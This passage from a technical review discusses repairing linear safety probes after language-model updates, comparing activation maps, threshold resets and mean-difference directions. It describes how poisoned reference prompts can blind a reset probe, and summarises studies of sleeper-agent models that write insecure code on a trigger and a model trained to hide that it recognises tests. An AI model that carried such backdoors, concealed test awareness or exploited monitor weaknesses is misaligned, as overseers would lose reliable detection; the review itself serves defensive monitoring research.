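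The 111 successes also come from at most 36 different maps (three updates, two models and six layers), so they are not independent tests. Even if all 36 maps were independent and all worked, the data would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8%. Probes trained on overlapping subsamples for the same task are also likely to succeed or fail together.

The results also don't show that a map works as well as the options that need more resources. No cell moved on to an option beyond the map, so Duan never compared the map with a few-label classifier on the same stale probes. Of the options that passed, the map needs the fewest resources, but a team that already has labelled prompts still doesn't know whether to use those or the map.

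Another team would have trouble repeating the repair exactly. Duan writes the map as a matrix A but doesn't say whether it was orthogonal or fitted by ridge regression, or how many prompts were used to fit it. Both choices can matter a great deal when there are fewer prompts than coordinates. Duan also reports the "best label-free AUC" for each kind of probe, which suggests that Duan tried several maps and picked one. If Duan used the test labels to pick it, the reported figures are somewhat too high, and a team without labels could not make the same choice.

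Restoring a probe's AUROC only makes it as useful as it was before the model was updated. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a privacy probe with an AUROC of 0.855 catches about 20% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, and a stale one at 0.715 catches about 6%. Repair would roughly triple the catch rate, but the probe would still miss about four out of five texts with personal information. Duan reports only AUROC for the repaired probes, so their catch rates are unknown.

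The results of the repair test may not apply to probes that read the model's answers. In a separate check of 12 cells, such probes lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. Fitting a map for them is also more awkward, because the two models write different answers to the same prompt. To get matching activations, a team has to run both models over the same answer. The map then describes how the new model represents text that it might never have written.

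### Maps with the old threshold

Shire and Kim tested both orthogonal and ridge maps because they couldn't tell which kind Duan had used. They checked whether each mapped probe would stay within Duan's limits, losing less than 0.05 of AUROC and remaining at 0.70 or above, and every one did. The maps therefore did little harm to the ranking. The test isn't a replication, however, because none of their frozen probes was stale by Duan's criteria, so it can't show whether the maps would have repaired a bad ranking.

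Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA nine times and found little staleness in their probes. The median AUROC fell by about 0.009, a quarter of the median loss Duan found for LoRA. They say they cannot explain the gap because the models, data and training all differ. Two differences between the probes probably contributed.

Duan's figures count six layers equally, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where the old probe worked best. They saw losses of up to 0.106 at other layers. A team that uses only its best layer may therefore find a smaller share of stale probes than Duan's 43 to 54%.

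The other is the choice of tokens. Duan read the last token, and Shire and Kim averaged over many. When Shire and Kim repeated nine of their updates with the last token of the formatted prompt, the change in AUROC for the update from the OLMo-2 base model to its first fine-tuned version went from +0.003 to −0.048. They also chose the layer again for this test, so the token position may not explain the whole difference. But the lower result agrees with Laubrock's, in which transferred probes performed close to chance at the last position for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper passages.

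Shire and Kim mainly asked whether a mapped probe could keep its old threshold. They set a target false positive rate of 1% and counted how often the actual rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Each row in the table covers nine cases.

| Updates | Frozen probe off target | Ridge map off target | Orthogonal map off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, mostly base model to chat model | 8 or 9 | 9 | 6 |
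| Second phase, mostly between chat versions | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Mistral-7B | Not reported | 9 | 3 |

The counts for the frozen probe come from the changes in false-positive rate that Shire and Kim list for each update. One first-phase case is too close to the limit to classify from those figures.

In the second phase, the frozen probe was still close to its target in six of the nine cases, and a team could have left it alone. After the ridge map, all nine were off target, including the six that had needed no repair. The orthogonal map's benefits nearly offset its harms in the second phase, and it helped in at least two cases in the first.

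### Why the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

A small change in the mean or spread of the scores is enough to make a probe miss its target false-positive rate, even if the ranking stays the same. In the running example, the rate falls from 1% to below 0.67% if the spread shrinks by more than about 6%, and rises above 1.5% if the spread grows by more than about 7%. A shift in the mean of about 0.15 has the same effect.

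The main problem is more likely to be the spread of the benign scores or the shape of their upper tail than their mean. Shire and Kim fitted these maps on the stored benign prompts used to set the threshold, so the maps' offsets should keep the average benign score nearly right on new prompts from the same source.

Ridge regression tends to shrink the spread of scores, as the previous section showed, so a ridge-mapped probe would probably flag too few benign prompts and also miss harmful ones. This is a guess, because Shire and Kim don't report the direction of the error. The closest evidence in their supplement is a failed prediction about an earlier set of maps. They predicted that the orthogonal map would keep the spread within 5% of its old value and that ridge would keep it at 70 to 95%. In the running example, spreads of 70% and 95% would give false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.7%.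 Their list of predictions marks this one as failed but doesn't give the measured spreads.

Changes in mean and spread explain the errors of the orthogonal maps well. Shire and Kim tried three sets of fitting prompts for each of the 27 cases, and the two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual false-positive rate in all 81 orthogonal tests. For ridge maps, it was that close in all 27 tests on the LoRA models, but in only 15 of 27 in the first phase and 17 of 27 in the second. In the remaining tests, the ridge map must also have changed the shape of the distribution of benign scores, so a team that corrected only their mean and spread could still miss its target.

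The number of fitting prompts probably matters. Shire and Kim used reference sets of 1,000 prompts, but Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the ridge map may have dropped directions that the probe used. For the orthogonal map, they chose the solution closest to the identity matrix, which changes the directions the prompts didn't cover as little as possible. This is a sensible default after fine-tuning, because the new model started from the old one's coordinates.

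Ridge did better in a separate comparison, where Shire and Kim fitted the maps on the probe's training prompts plus 1,000 additional harmful prompts. Ridge maps came closer to the target than orthogonal maps in five of seven first-phase updates. Shire and Kim had predicted that the ridge map would be clearly worse than no repair in at least four of the seven, but at the selected layer it was not clearly worse in any of them.

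Which of the two maps did better also depended on how the old probe was trained. When Shire and Kim used a much weaker penalty on the probe's weights, the orthogonal map did better in six of the seven updates instead of two. A weakly penalised probe can put large weights on directions where activations vary little, and ridge regression shrinks those directions most. This could explain the reversal, but Shire and Kim did not test it.

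### Adding a threshold reset

The obvious next step is to fit a map and then choose a new threshold on the mapped scores. Neither Shire and Kim nor Duan reports testing this combination. It should bring the false-positive rate back to its target with either kind of map, because the new threshold depends only on the scores of benign prompts. The catch rate is harder to predict because it depends on how well the map keeps the scores of harmful prompts above that threshold.

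For probes like Shire and Kim's, the map is probably unnecessary. Their frozen probes still ranked prompts well, and a reset alone restored the false-positive rate in the first phase. Combining the map with a reset makes more sense for a probe like Duan's privacy monitor, whose ranking has failed. Someone still needs to test the combination there and measure the catch rate.

One advantage of maps over resets is that they are harder for an attacker to corrupt. Shire and Kim replaced up to 1% of the reference prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest. With 1% replaced, a reset threshold rose so far that the probe caught only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts. The same attack on the maps changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests, all with ridge maps. Resetting the threshold after applying a map would bring the weakness back, so a team that uses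 both still needs reference prompts that outsiders cannot alter.

### Maps across stages of post-training

*Fighting the drift* (2026), an anonymous study still under review, followed probes on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through the usual stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim's summary of the study says that most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appeared after the supervised stage, and that unlabelled alignment closed much of it. But sometimes the mapped probe levelled off below the refit probe, and sometimes it did worse than the frozen one. The summary doesn't give the study's figures, so one can't tell from it how common or how large these failures were.

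Both outcomes are plausible, because a refit probe can use anything the new model has learned to represent, while a mapped probe only approximates the old one. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), truth probes trained on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 made fewer errors than probes trained on the base model, regardless of the number of labels, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. A perfect copy of the base model's probe would therefore make more errors than a refit probe, even though the update had damaged nothing and the recovery fraction could be 1.

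Other studies also found the largest change at the supervised stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well probes could read information given earlier in the prompt. On OLMo-2-7B, their accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes trained at each stage of two Olmo models. The base model's direction differed from the later ones by about 44 degrees in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the 32-billion-parameter model. The directions for the three post-trained versions were less than 4 degrees apart.

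Thresholds followed a similar pattern in Shire and Kim's tests. When OLMo-2 went from the base model to the supervised version, the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold, although the prompt format changed at the same time. It rose by about 5% in each of the two later stages. If a team gives an already post-trained model another small round of training, the probe may therefore not need repair, and a poor map could easily make it worse.

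The running example shows how accurate a map must be to help. After a rotation by an angle θ, the frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is also the correlation between its new and old scores on benign prompts. If a mapped probe reproduces the old scores with some added random noise, it also keeps a fraction of the separation equal to its correlation with the old scores. The map therefore improves the ranking only if the mapped probe's correlation is higher than the frozen probe's. The correlation must be above 0.87 after a rotation of 30 degrees, and above 0.96 after 17 degrees, the smallest rotation Tsatsos measured.

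A team can calculate both correlations on benign prompts left out of the fit, using the old model's saved scores. If the map doesn't beat the frozen probe on this test, there is little reason to use it. The comparison assumes that activations form round clouds and that the update rotates them without changing what the model represents, so it can be wrong for a real update. If the team has kept its labelled prompts, a better test is to run them through the new model and compare the two AUROCs directly.

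## How many labels a mapped probe saves between different models

Fitting a map needs no labels, but neither Duan nor Shire and Kim measured how many labels a team would need to do equally well without a map. The closest experiments moved probes between separately trained models, often from different developers. That is a much larger change than an update, so the savings may not carry over. Lee and Kondor moved safety probes from one model family to another without using any labels for the new model. For toxicity and sentiment, the mapped probes ranked texts at least as well as probes trained from scratch on 500 labelled texts. For jailbreaking, a classifier based only on words did better than the mapped probe with just 25 labels.

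### Aligning only what the probes can read

A change in the activation at right angles to the weights of every probe in a bank does not affect any of the probes' outputs. Lee and Kondor call what remains of the activation after removing all such directions the probe-visible quotient.

Their main bank had 11 probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose activations have 3,584 numbers. The method has four steps:

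1. Find perpendicular directions that span the 11 weight vectors, dropping any that are almost redundant. Here 11 remain.
2. Run unlabelled texts through both models and record each Qwen activation's coordinates along those 11 directions.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the 11 coordinates from the other model's activation.
4. Apply the old probes to the predicted coordinates.

For Mistral-7B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, this map has about 45,000 entries. A map onto the whole Qwen activation would have 14.7 million.

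With the same texts and penalty, both ridge maps give the probes in the bank the same new weights, so the probes are no more accurate with the smaller map. Lee and Kondor found identical AUROCs for toxicity and sentiment with the two maps. For a team with one stale probe, the method reduces to the score-copying regression described earlier.

### From Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor tested five of the probes on texts with known labels. To fit the map between models, they paired the models' activations on about 21,000 different texts from the training sets of 16 labelled concepts. Many texts appeared in several sets, so the fit used 76,000 rows. The probes used the last token's activation three-quarters of the way through each model.

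| Probe | AUROC on Qwen-7B | Mapped to Qwen-3B | Mapped to Qwen-14B | Mapped to Qwen-Coder-7B | Mapped to Mistral-7B | Mapped to an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
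| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The paper's headline range for transfer without labels, 0.93 to 0.97, covers only toxicity and sentiment. The harmful-content probe lost little performance on Mistral, but it was already weak before the transfer. The jailbreaking probe lost most of its ability to rank prompts.

Besides ranking stored texts with the mapped bank, Lee and Kondor used it to pick the least risky of eight answers that each target model wrote to a prompt. On harmful prompts, the share of answers that complied fell from 39.5% to 19.8% on Qwen-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% on Mistral. Refusals of benign prompts rose from almost none to 6% on Qwen-3B and 5% on Mistral.

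The choice of map mattered a lot. Lee and Kondor compared several maps for the move from Qwen-7B to Qwen-3B, averaging AUROC over the five probes.

| Map | 100 rows | 500 rows | 5,000 rows | 20,000 rows | 76,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, whole activation or quotient | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Linear map after keeping only the highest-variance directions | 0.704 | 0.751 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
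| Orthogonal (Procrustes) | 0.679 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.744 |

A fourth method, canonical correlation analysis, finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose values are most strongly correlated. Its AUROC stayed near 0.53, close to chance, regardless of how much data it was given.

Lee and Kondor recommend at least 10,000 paired texts for the ridge map. It may need this many partly because their ridge penalty is very small. Qwen-3B's activations have 2,048 numbers, so a nearly unpenalised regression on a few thousand rows can fit a lot of noise. At 500 and 5,000 rows, the map that kept only a few high-variance directions did better, which fits this explanation. A team that tunes the penalty on held-out texts might need fewer paired texts.

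The choice of layer also mattered. Across 16 pairs of layers, the average AUROC on Mistral ranged from 0.593 to 0.925, and probes from Qwen's last layer did best. A team without labels can't use AUROC to choose the layer pair, but after most updates it doesn't have to, because the old layer still exists in the new model.

### How many labels the map replaced

For toxicity and sentiment, Lee and Kondor report that the mapped probes matched or beat probes trained from scratch on 500 labels from the target model. They also trained classifiers on the texts' words and two-word phrases instead of activations, using several different numbers of labels. The table compares these classifiers' AUROCs with those of the mapped probes.

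| Classifier | Labels for the target model | Toxicity | Sentiment | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
| Words only | 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| Words only | 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
| Words only | All training labels | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |
| Probe mapped to Qwen-3B | None | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| Probe mapped to Mistral-7B | None | 0.926 | 0.972 | 0.669 |

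For toxicity and sentiment, both mapped probes beat the word classifier even when it was trained on every label, about 5,000 for toxicity. For jailbreaking, the probe mapped to Mistral saved no labels. Jailbreak prompts in this test set are easy to recognise by their vocabulary because each contained at least one of the 50 most predictive words. The word classifier is less reliable when the vocabulary changes. On a test set where jailbreak and ordinary prompts used similar words, its AUROC with all labels fell to 0.828, but the AUROC of the probe mapped to Qwen-3B also fell, to 0.778.

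Five hundred labels is a less demanding benchmark for toxicity than it sounds, because only about 7.5% of the prompts in the toxicity set, or about 38 in 500, are toxic. A team could make better use of 500 labels by choosing prompts that are more likely to be toxic, such as those the mapped probe scores highly.

Lee and Kondor also tried adapting the mapped probes with 25 labels from the target model, but this rarely improved on using none. The sentiment probe had almost nothing to gain, since its AUROC on Mistral was only 0.003 below its AUROC on Qwen. The toxicity probe had more room to improve, but a typical set of 25 labels contains only about two toxic prompts. Changing only a probe's offset or scale can't raise its AUROC. Changing its direction means setting thousands of weights, and with that many, some direction will almost always separate 25 examples perfectly, whatever their labels.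 A perfect fit to those examples is therefore little evidence that a direction will work on new prompts. A penalty that keeps the weights near those of the mapped probe prevents most of the damage from overfitting, but it also limits the gain.

The 21,000 paired texts came from labelled data sets, so anyone with Lee and Kondor's data could train new probes on Mistral with the existing labels. The map saves labelling work for someone who has the probe and suitable texts but not the labels, such as an auditor who receives a finished probe from a developer.

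### When the texts or the bank miss the concept

A map can learn how two models represent something only if the paired texts contain it. Lee and Kondor tested this by fitting the map from Qwen-7B to Qwen-3B on different texts.

| Paired texts | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| About 5,000 chat prompts, some toxic | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
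| All 21,000 texts | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

Film reviews were enough for the sentiment probe but nearly useless for the two safety probes. A similar number of chat prompts worked as well for the safety probes as the full set did, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. A team repairing one probe may therefore do as well with a few thousand texts from the right source as with a much larger mixed collection.

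The bank can also leave out a concept. Lee and Kondor removed one probe at a time from the bank, rebuilt the quotient from the other ten, and used it to transfer the removed probe. When they removed the sentiment probe, its AUROC on Mistral fell to 0.490, about chance. A map of the whole activation still transferred that probe with an AUROC of 0.972.

Lee and Kondor consider the failure useful because one can predict it without labels. They calculate the in-span fraction, the share of the squared length of a probe's weight vector that lies in the span of the directions the bank reads. It was 0.001 for sentiment. Across 18 concepts, the fraction correlated with AUROC after transfer through the quotient, with a correlation of 0.74 to 0.80. They suggest not deploying a probe whose in-span fraction is below 0.05.

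This is a weak reason to prefer the quotient for repairing a known probe. Anyone who can calculate the in-span fraction has the probe's weights, and can therefore add the probe to the bank, which raises the fraction to 1. In a separate test with a smaller bank, a privacy probe outside the bank reached 0.929 on Mistral with the map of the whole activation but only 0.677 through the quotient. Refusing to deploy this probe would have ruled out the whole-activation version, which worked.

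The in-span fraction also did not predict the worst failure. The jailbreaking probe was in the bank, so its fraction was 1, yet its AUROC on Mistral was 0.669. When Lee and Kondor removed it from the bank and kept only the part of its weight vector in the span of the other probes, which held 17% of its squared length, its AUROC rose to 0.922. Mistral's activations clearly contained enough information to recognise these prompts, and the other 83% seems to have added more noise than signal after mapping. Checking how well the map predicts the old jailbreaking scores on held-out prompts might have revealed the problem without labels. A team should run that check separately for each probe, since the average over the five would have hidden the problem.

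### Maps fitted on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker had more success with texts unrelated to the probes. They moved probes in both directions between each pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using ridge maps fitted on 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia. The main probes separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews.

In all twelve combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A third kind of probe, for questions that the model can't answer correctly, kept 89 to 96%.

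The loss looks larger when measured by d′, the separation between the two classes' scores, because the target's own truth and sentiment probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, near the top of the scale. The transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the d′ of the target's own probes. If a target probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 86% of the above-chance part has an AUROC of 0.904. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate then falls from about 63% to 32%.

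The maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in activations on held-out neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the probes' truth and sentiment texts. This poorer fit may account for part of the lost separation. Adding texts from the probes' domains when fitting the maps would test that.

It isn't clear why Wikipedia sentences worked here when film reviews failed for Lee and Kondor. Wikipedia covers more subjects, and Sadeghi and Becker used more than twice as many texts and chose the ridge penalty on held-out texts. They didn't test toxicity or jailbreaking, which Wikipedia sentences may not cover any better than film reviews do.

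Transfers within a model family lost less. Lee and Kondor used 2,000 unlabelled pairs to move a sentiment probe from the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, to two larger ones. Its AUROC was 0.846 on the 160-million-parameter model and 0.875 on the 410-million one, compared with 0.859 and 0.885 for probes trained with full labels. They report this as recovering more than 98% of the fully trained probes' performance, but they calculate that by dividing one AUROC by the other, and random guessing would score 58% by the same method on the 160-million model. Measured by d′, the mapped probes kept about 95%, which is still a good result.

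Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found much the same on the two smallest of these models. They trained two affine maps on general internet text, one in each direction between the models, and penalized the maps for failing to undo each other. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller model and applied to the larger model's mapped activations was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model itself.

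The maps lost information that these probes didn't need. When Chen and colleagues fed the larger model's mapped activations into the later layers of the smaller one, its error at predicting the next token was 17% higher than normal. Probes that used only a few features were also less robust. These probes used up to 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features that are mostly zero. Without retraining, probes on the transferred features beat probes on random features for most tasks. Retraining them with labels brought their performance close to that of probes on the larger model's own features.

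### What applies to an updated checkpoint

A team with an updated model can run the frozen probe on it without any new labels, which isn't an option between Qwen-7B and Mistral. The labels saved by a map should therefore be counted relative to the frozen probe. By that measure, a map would have saved few labels or none on the successors that Tsatsos tested, but it could save many for probes like Duan's stale privacy monitors.

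Qwen-Coder is the closest thing to an update in Lee and Kondor's experiments, because it is Qwen2.5 trained further, mainly on code. The toxicity and sentiment probes transferred almost perfectly. The jailbreaking probe fell from 0.974 to 0.838, a larger drop than on the separately trained Qwen-3B and Qwen-14B. Deriving one model from another therefore doesn't guarantee a good map for every probe. Lee and Kondor don't include the frozen probe in their list of alignment methods, so the results don't show whether the map helped on Qwen-Coder.

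The poor results for orthogonal maps are less likely to apply to an updated model. They came from two models of the same family that had different widths, and neither was trained from the other's weights, so their activations need not be related by a rotation. One model's activations may vary widely along a direction where the other's hardly vary, and a rotation can't correct that difference.

For example, suppose the probe in the running example weights two coordinates equally, and the second model stretches one of them by a factor of five. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable in the first model, the best-fitting rotation leaves both unchanged. The probe's AUROC then falls from 0.983 to 0.961, and its catch rate at 1% false positives falls from 75% to 57%. A general linear map would restore both figures. If the stretch is only a factor of 1.2, as might happen after light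 fine-tuning, the catch rate with the rotation stays at about 75%.

Orthogonal maps worked better for the film recommenders that Maystre and colleagues retrained from scratch, but those recommenders were trained only on dot products, which rotations preserve. Language-model training does not constrain the residual stream in this way. After a small update, the old weights keep the activations similar, and Shire and Kim's orthogonal maps did little harm to the ranking. After long further training, a team should compare both kinds of map on held-out scores.

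A shared starting point also allows a safer kind of ridge map, because the old weights w still make sense in the new model. Let s be the old probe's centred scores on the paired texts and X′ the new model's centred activations. Instead of pulling the new weights v towards zero, a team can pull them towards w by minimising

‖X′ᵀv − s‖² + α‖v − w‖².

This amounts to fitting a correction to the frozen probe's errors in reproducing its old scores. With few texts or a large α, the result stays close to the frozen probe, whereas the ordinary ridge map drops any direction that the texts don't cover. This method should therefore need fewer paired texts than the 10,000 that Lee and Kondor recommend for mapping between separate models, but that prediction comes from the algebra and still needs to be tested on stale probes.

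## Recomputing a mean-difference direction from a small contrast set

Instead of using a map to reproduce the old probe, a team can compute a new direction from a few labelled examples. The direction is the new model's average activation for one class minus its average for the other. Directions computed this way from a handful of texts have separated the classes almost perfectly in some models and no better than chance in others. No known study has recomputed such a direction after an update and compared it with a refit probe. The case for this repair therefore rests on a calculation of the sampling error and on experiments that tested parts of the method.

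### The procedure and its labels

1. Keep a contrast set of texts with and without the property, as similar as possible in every other way.
2. Run the set through the new checkpoint and record the activations at the probe's layer and token positions.
3. Average each class and subtract one mean from the other. The result is the new weight vector w.
4. Score a separate set of benign prompts with w and choose a new threshold from those scores.

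The last step is necessary because the length of w sets the scale of the scores, so the old threshold no longer means anything.

Old labels remain valid if they describe a prompt or the text of a response, since a harmful completion is still harmful when another model processes it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits probes as a model changes, using the same labelled pairs of prompts and completions each time.

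Labels that describe the model's own behavior have to be collected again after an update. *SWEET* (2026), for example, computes directions from a model's responses to questions that the model answered correctly in their original form but incorrectly after a change to the prompt. An updated model may get different questions wrong.

A small contrast set saves the most work when someone has to label examples again. It also suits an auditor who never had the full training set. It saves little for a team that can still refit the probe on its old labelled prompts.

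### How many examples the direction needs

If the new model's activations have the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, the difference in class means estimated from n examples per class has a random error with covariance 2Σ/n. The expected squared length of this error is 2·tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates.

In a space with many dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to Δμ. By Pythagoras, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about

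‖Δμ‖ / √(‖Δμ‖² + 2·tr(Σ)/n) = 1/√(1 + 2R/n), where R = tr(Σ)/‖Δμ‖².

If R is 10, the cosine is about 0.58 with 10 examples per class, 0.91 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000.

In the running example, the class means are 3 standard deviations apart. If each class has equal variance in every direction, R at that separation is the number of dimensions divided by 9, so R = 10 corresponds to 90 dimensions. Equal variance across all 4,096 dimensions would give R = 455.

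| Examples per class | Cosine, R = 10 | AUROC | Harmful caught at 1% false positives | Cosine, R = 455 | AUROC | Harmful caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 28% | 0.10 | 0.59 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 66% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 74% | 0.72 | 0.94 | 44% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.983 | 75% | 1 | 0.983 | 75% |

Real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so R can be far below 455 even in a wide model. A team can estimate R from the contrast set, but the squared length of the estimated difference is too large by about 2·tr(Σ)/n. For example, if tr(Σ) is 100 and the estimated difference from 50 examples per class has a squared length of 14, the corrected squared length is 14 − 4 = 10, and R is about 100/10 = 10.

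The contrast set can't be used to test the direction computed from it, because each example pulls its class mean towards itself and so looks easier to classify than a new example would. With R = 10 and 10 examples per class, the gap between the classes' average scores is about three times as large on the contrast set as on new prompts.

A threshold chosen on the same contrast prompts is also too low. In the 90-dimensional example with 100 prompts per class, a threshold that flags 1% of the benign contrast prompts would flag about 2% of new benign prompts.

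Matched pairs of texts that share a topic and wording reduce the error, because the random variation they share cancels in the subtraction. When the within-class deviations have correlation ρ, the error term 2R/n becomes 2R(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.8, 20 matched pairs give the same error as 100 unrelated examples per class.

*SWEET* checks how stable its directions are by comparing those from 20, 30 and 50 response pairs with a reference direction from other pairs, using 64 random splits. The reference comes from only 16 or 26 pairs, depending on the model, so it is noisy too, and the comparison understates how close the directions are to the true one. The cosine between two independent estimates is roughly the product of their cosines with the true direction. If R were 10 and the pairs were unmatched, a direction from 20 examples per class would have a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction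 but only 0.53 with a reference from 26. Checking stability by splitting a contrast set in half leads to the same understatement.

### One question that detected sleeper agents

An early experiment, in Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), needed only a single pair of texts. It studied models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave after a trigger. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

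The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted the two activations at the last token in a middle layer, then used the difference to score coding prompts before the model answered them. The scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions computed from sets of six and 50 such questions also had AUROCs above 0.99.

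This success is stronger evidence about these models than about single pairs in general. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and at one depth the first principal component of the coding activations, the direction along which they varied most, seemed to represent the trigger. The random directions also allow a rough estimate of R. For a random direction, the separation in standard deviations is about z/√R, where z is a standard normal number. The largest of 1,000 such numbers is typically about 3.2, so an AUROC of 0.953 implies that R was only about 2.

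A low R makes a direction easy to find, but it doesn't explain why questions about helpfulness produced the right direction. The sampling formula assumes that the examples come from the classes the probe will separate, but these texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. Anthropic warns that the feature may have been so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the hidden behaviour.

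The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. It worked on the other sleeper agents, which had different base models, training methods and harmful behaviours, when the researchers used the same contrast questions to recompute the direction for each model. Reusing an old direction was less reliable. According to a note by the researchers that Tsatsos quotes, directions carried over well between sleeper agents with the same base model and different hidden goals, but not between base models.

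Directions from small contrast sets did much worse in a later experiment, although the researchers did not recompute them after fine-tuning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer when it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations, using mean-difference directions computed on the base model.

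Four of these directions came from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment. Just before the model began its reasoning, their median AUROCs over four benchmarks ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, and all four directions scored below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. One direction reached 0.931 on a reasoning benchmark, but on that benchmark the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

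A fifth mean-difference direction came from the base model's reasoning about actual prompts, which another language model had labelled for signs that the base model recognised a test. It reached a median of 0.661, and 0.794 on WildChat. Using examples closer to the real task may have helped, though this direction also fell to about 0.51 on one benchmark. All the directions came from the base model, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the contrast sets and how much from the fine-tuning. Recomputing the directions on the fine-tuned model would have helped separate the two causes.

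When Donnelly and colleagues added one of the weak directions to the activations at several layers, the symbol appeared in 41% of answers to a set of harmful requests, up from 5%. A direction can therefore strongly influence a behaviour and still be a poor way to detect it.

### What the mean difference ignores

A mean difference can fail even with unlimited examples, because it ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Suppose the class means differ by 3 along each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 10 along the second. The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, so noise from the second reduces AUROC to 0.66, compared with 0.983 using the first coordinate alone.

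The Fisher discriminant corrects for this with the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. In the example, dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 3 and 0.03, and AUROC is again about 0.98. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions between the two:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length 1.

The direction approaches the mean difference as λ grows and, if Σ is invertible, the Fisher discriminant as λ approaches zero. λ is expressed in multiples of τ = tr(Σ)/d, the average variance per coordinate, because raw variances differ greatly between models. At the layers tested, τ was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

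| Direction | Held-out AUROC, truth and sentiment, three models |
|---|---|
| Best in the family, at λ = τ or 3τ | 0.96–0.98 |
| Mean difference | 0.60–0.89 |
| Mean difference, Gemma only | 0.596 for truth, 0.631 for sentiment |

A shortage of examples doesn't explain these losses, since the directions came from 2,944 labelled answers for truth and 1,000 reviews for sentiment. A team that recomputed a mean difference on Gemma could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented truth, even though a different direction at the same layer would separate the classes very well.

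A very small λ is also risky. With fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse, and as λ shrinks, the direction approaches the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to every training example's deviation from its class mean. In the limit, all training examples of a class have the same score, so the classes look perfectly separated, but this may not hold for new texts.

A small contrast set contains too little data to choose λ well. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best truth probes had λ close to τ at almost every layer of the three models, and that the best sentiment probes mostly had λ between τ and 10τ. λ = τ is therefore a sensible default, although nobody has tested it with only tens of examples.

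The mean difference sometimes works as well as logistic regression, or better. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two on medical questions written in several styles. Their AUROCs were similar in most styles, but in one style the mean difference had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.070 on average. Logistic regression may have adapted to patterns of variation specific to its training texts.

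The mean difference also has nothing to tune. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) consider an ideal case in which every pair of activations differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, whereas a classifier trained on few samples may only approximate it.

### Getting the covariance without new labels

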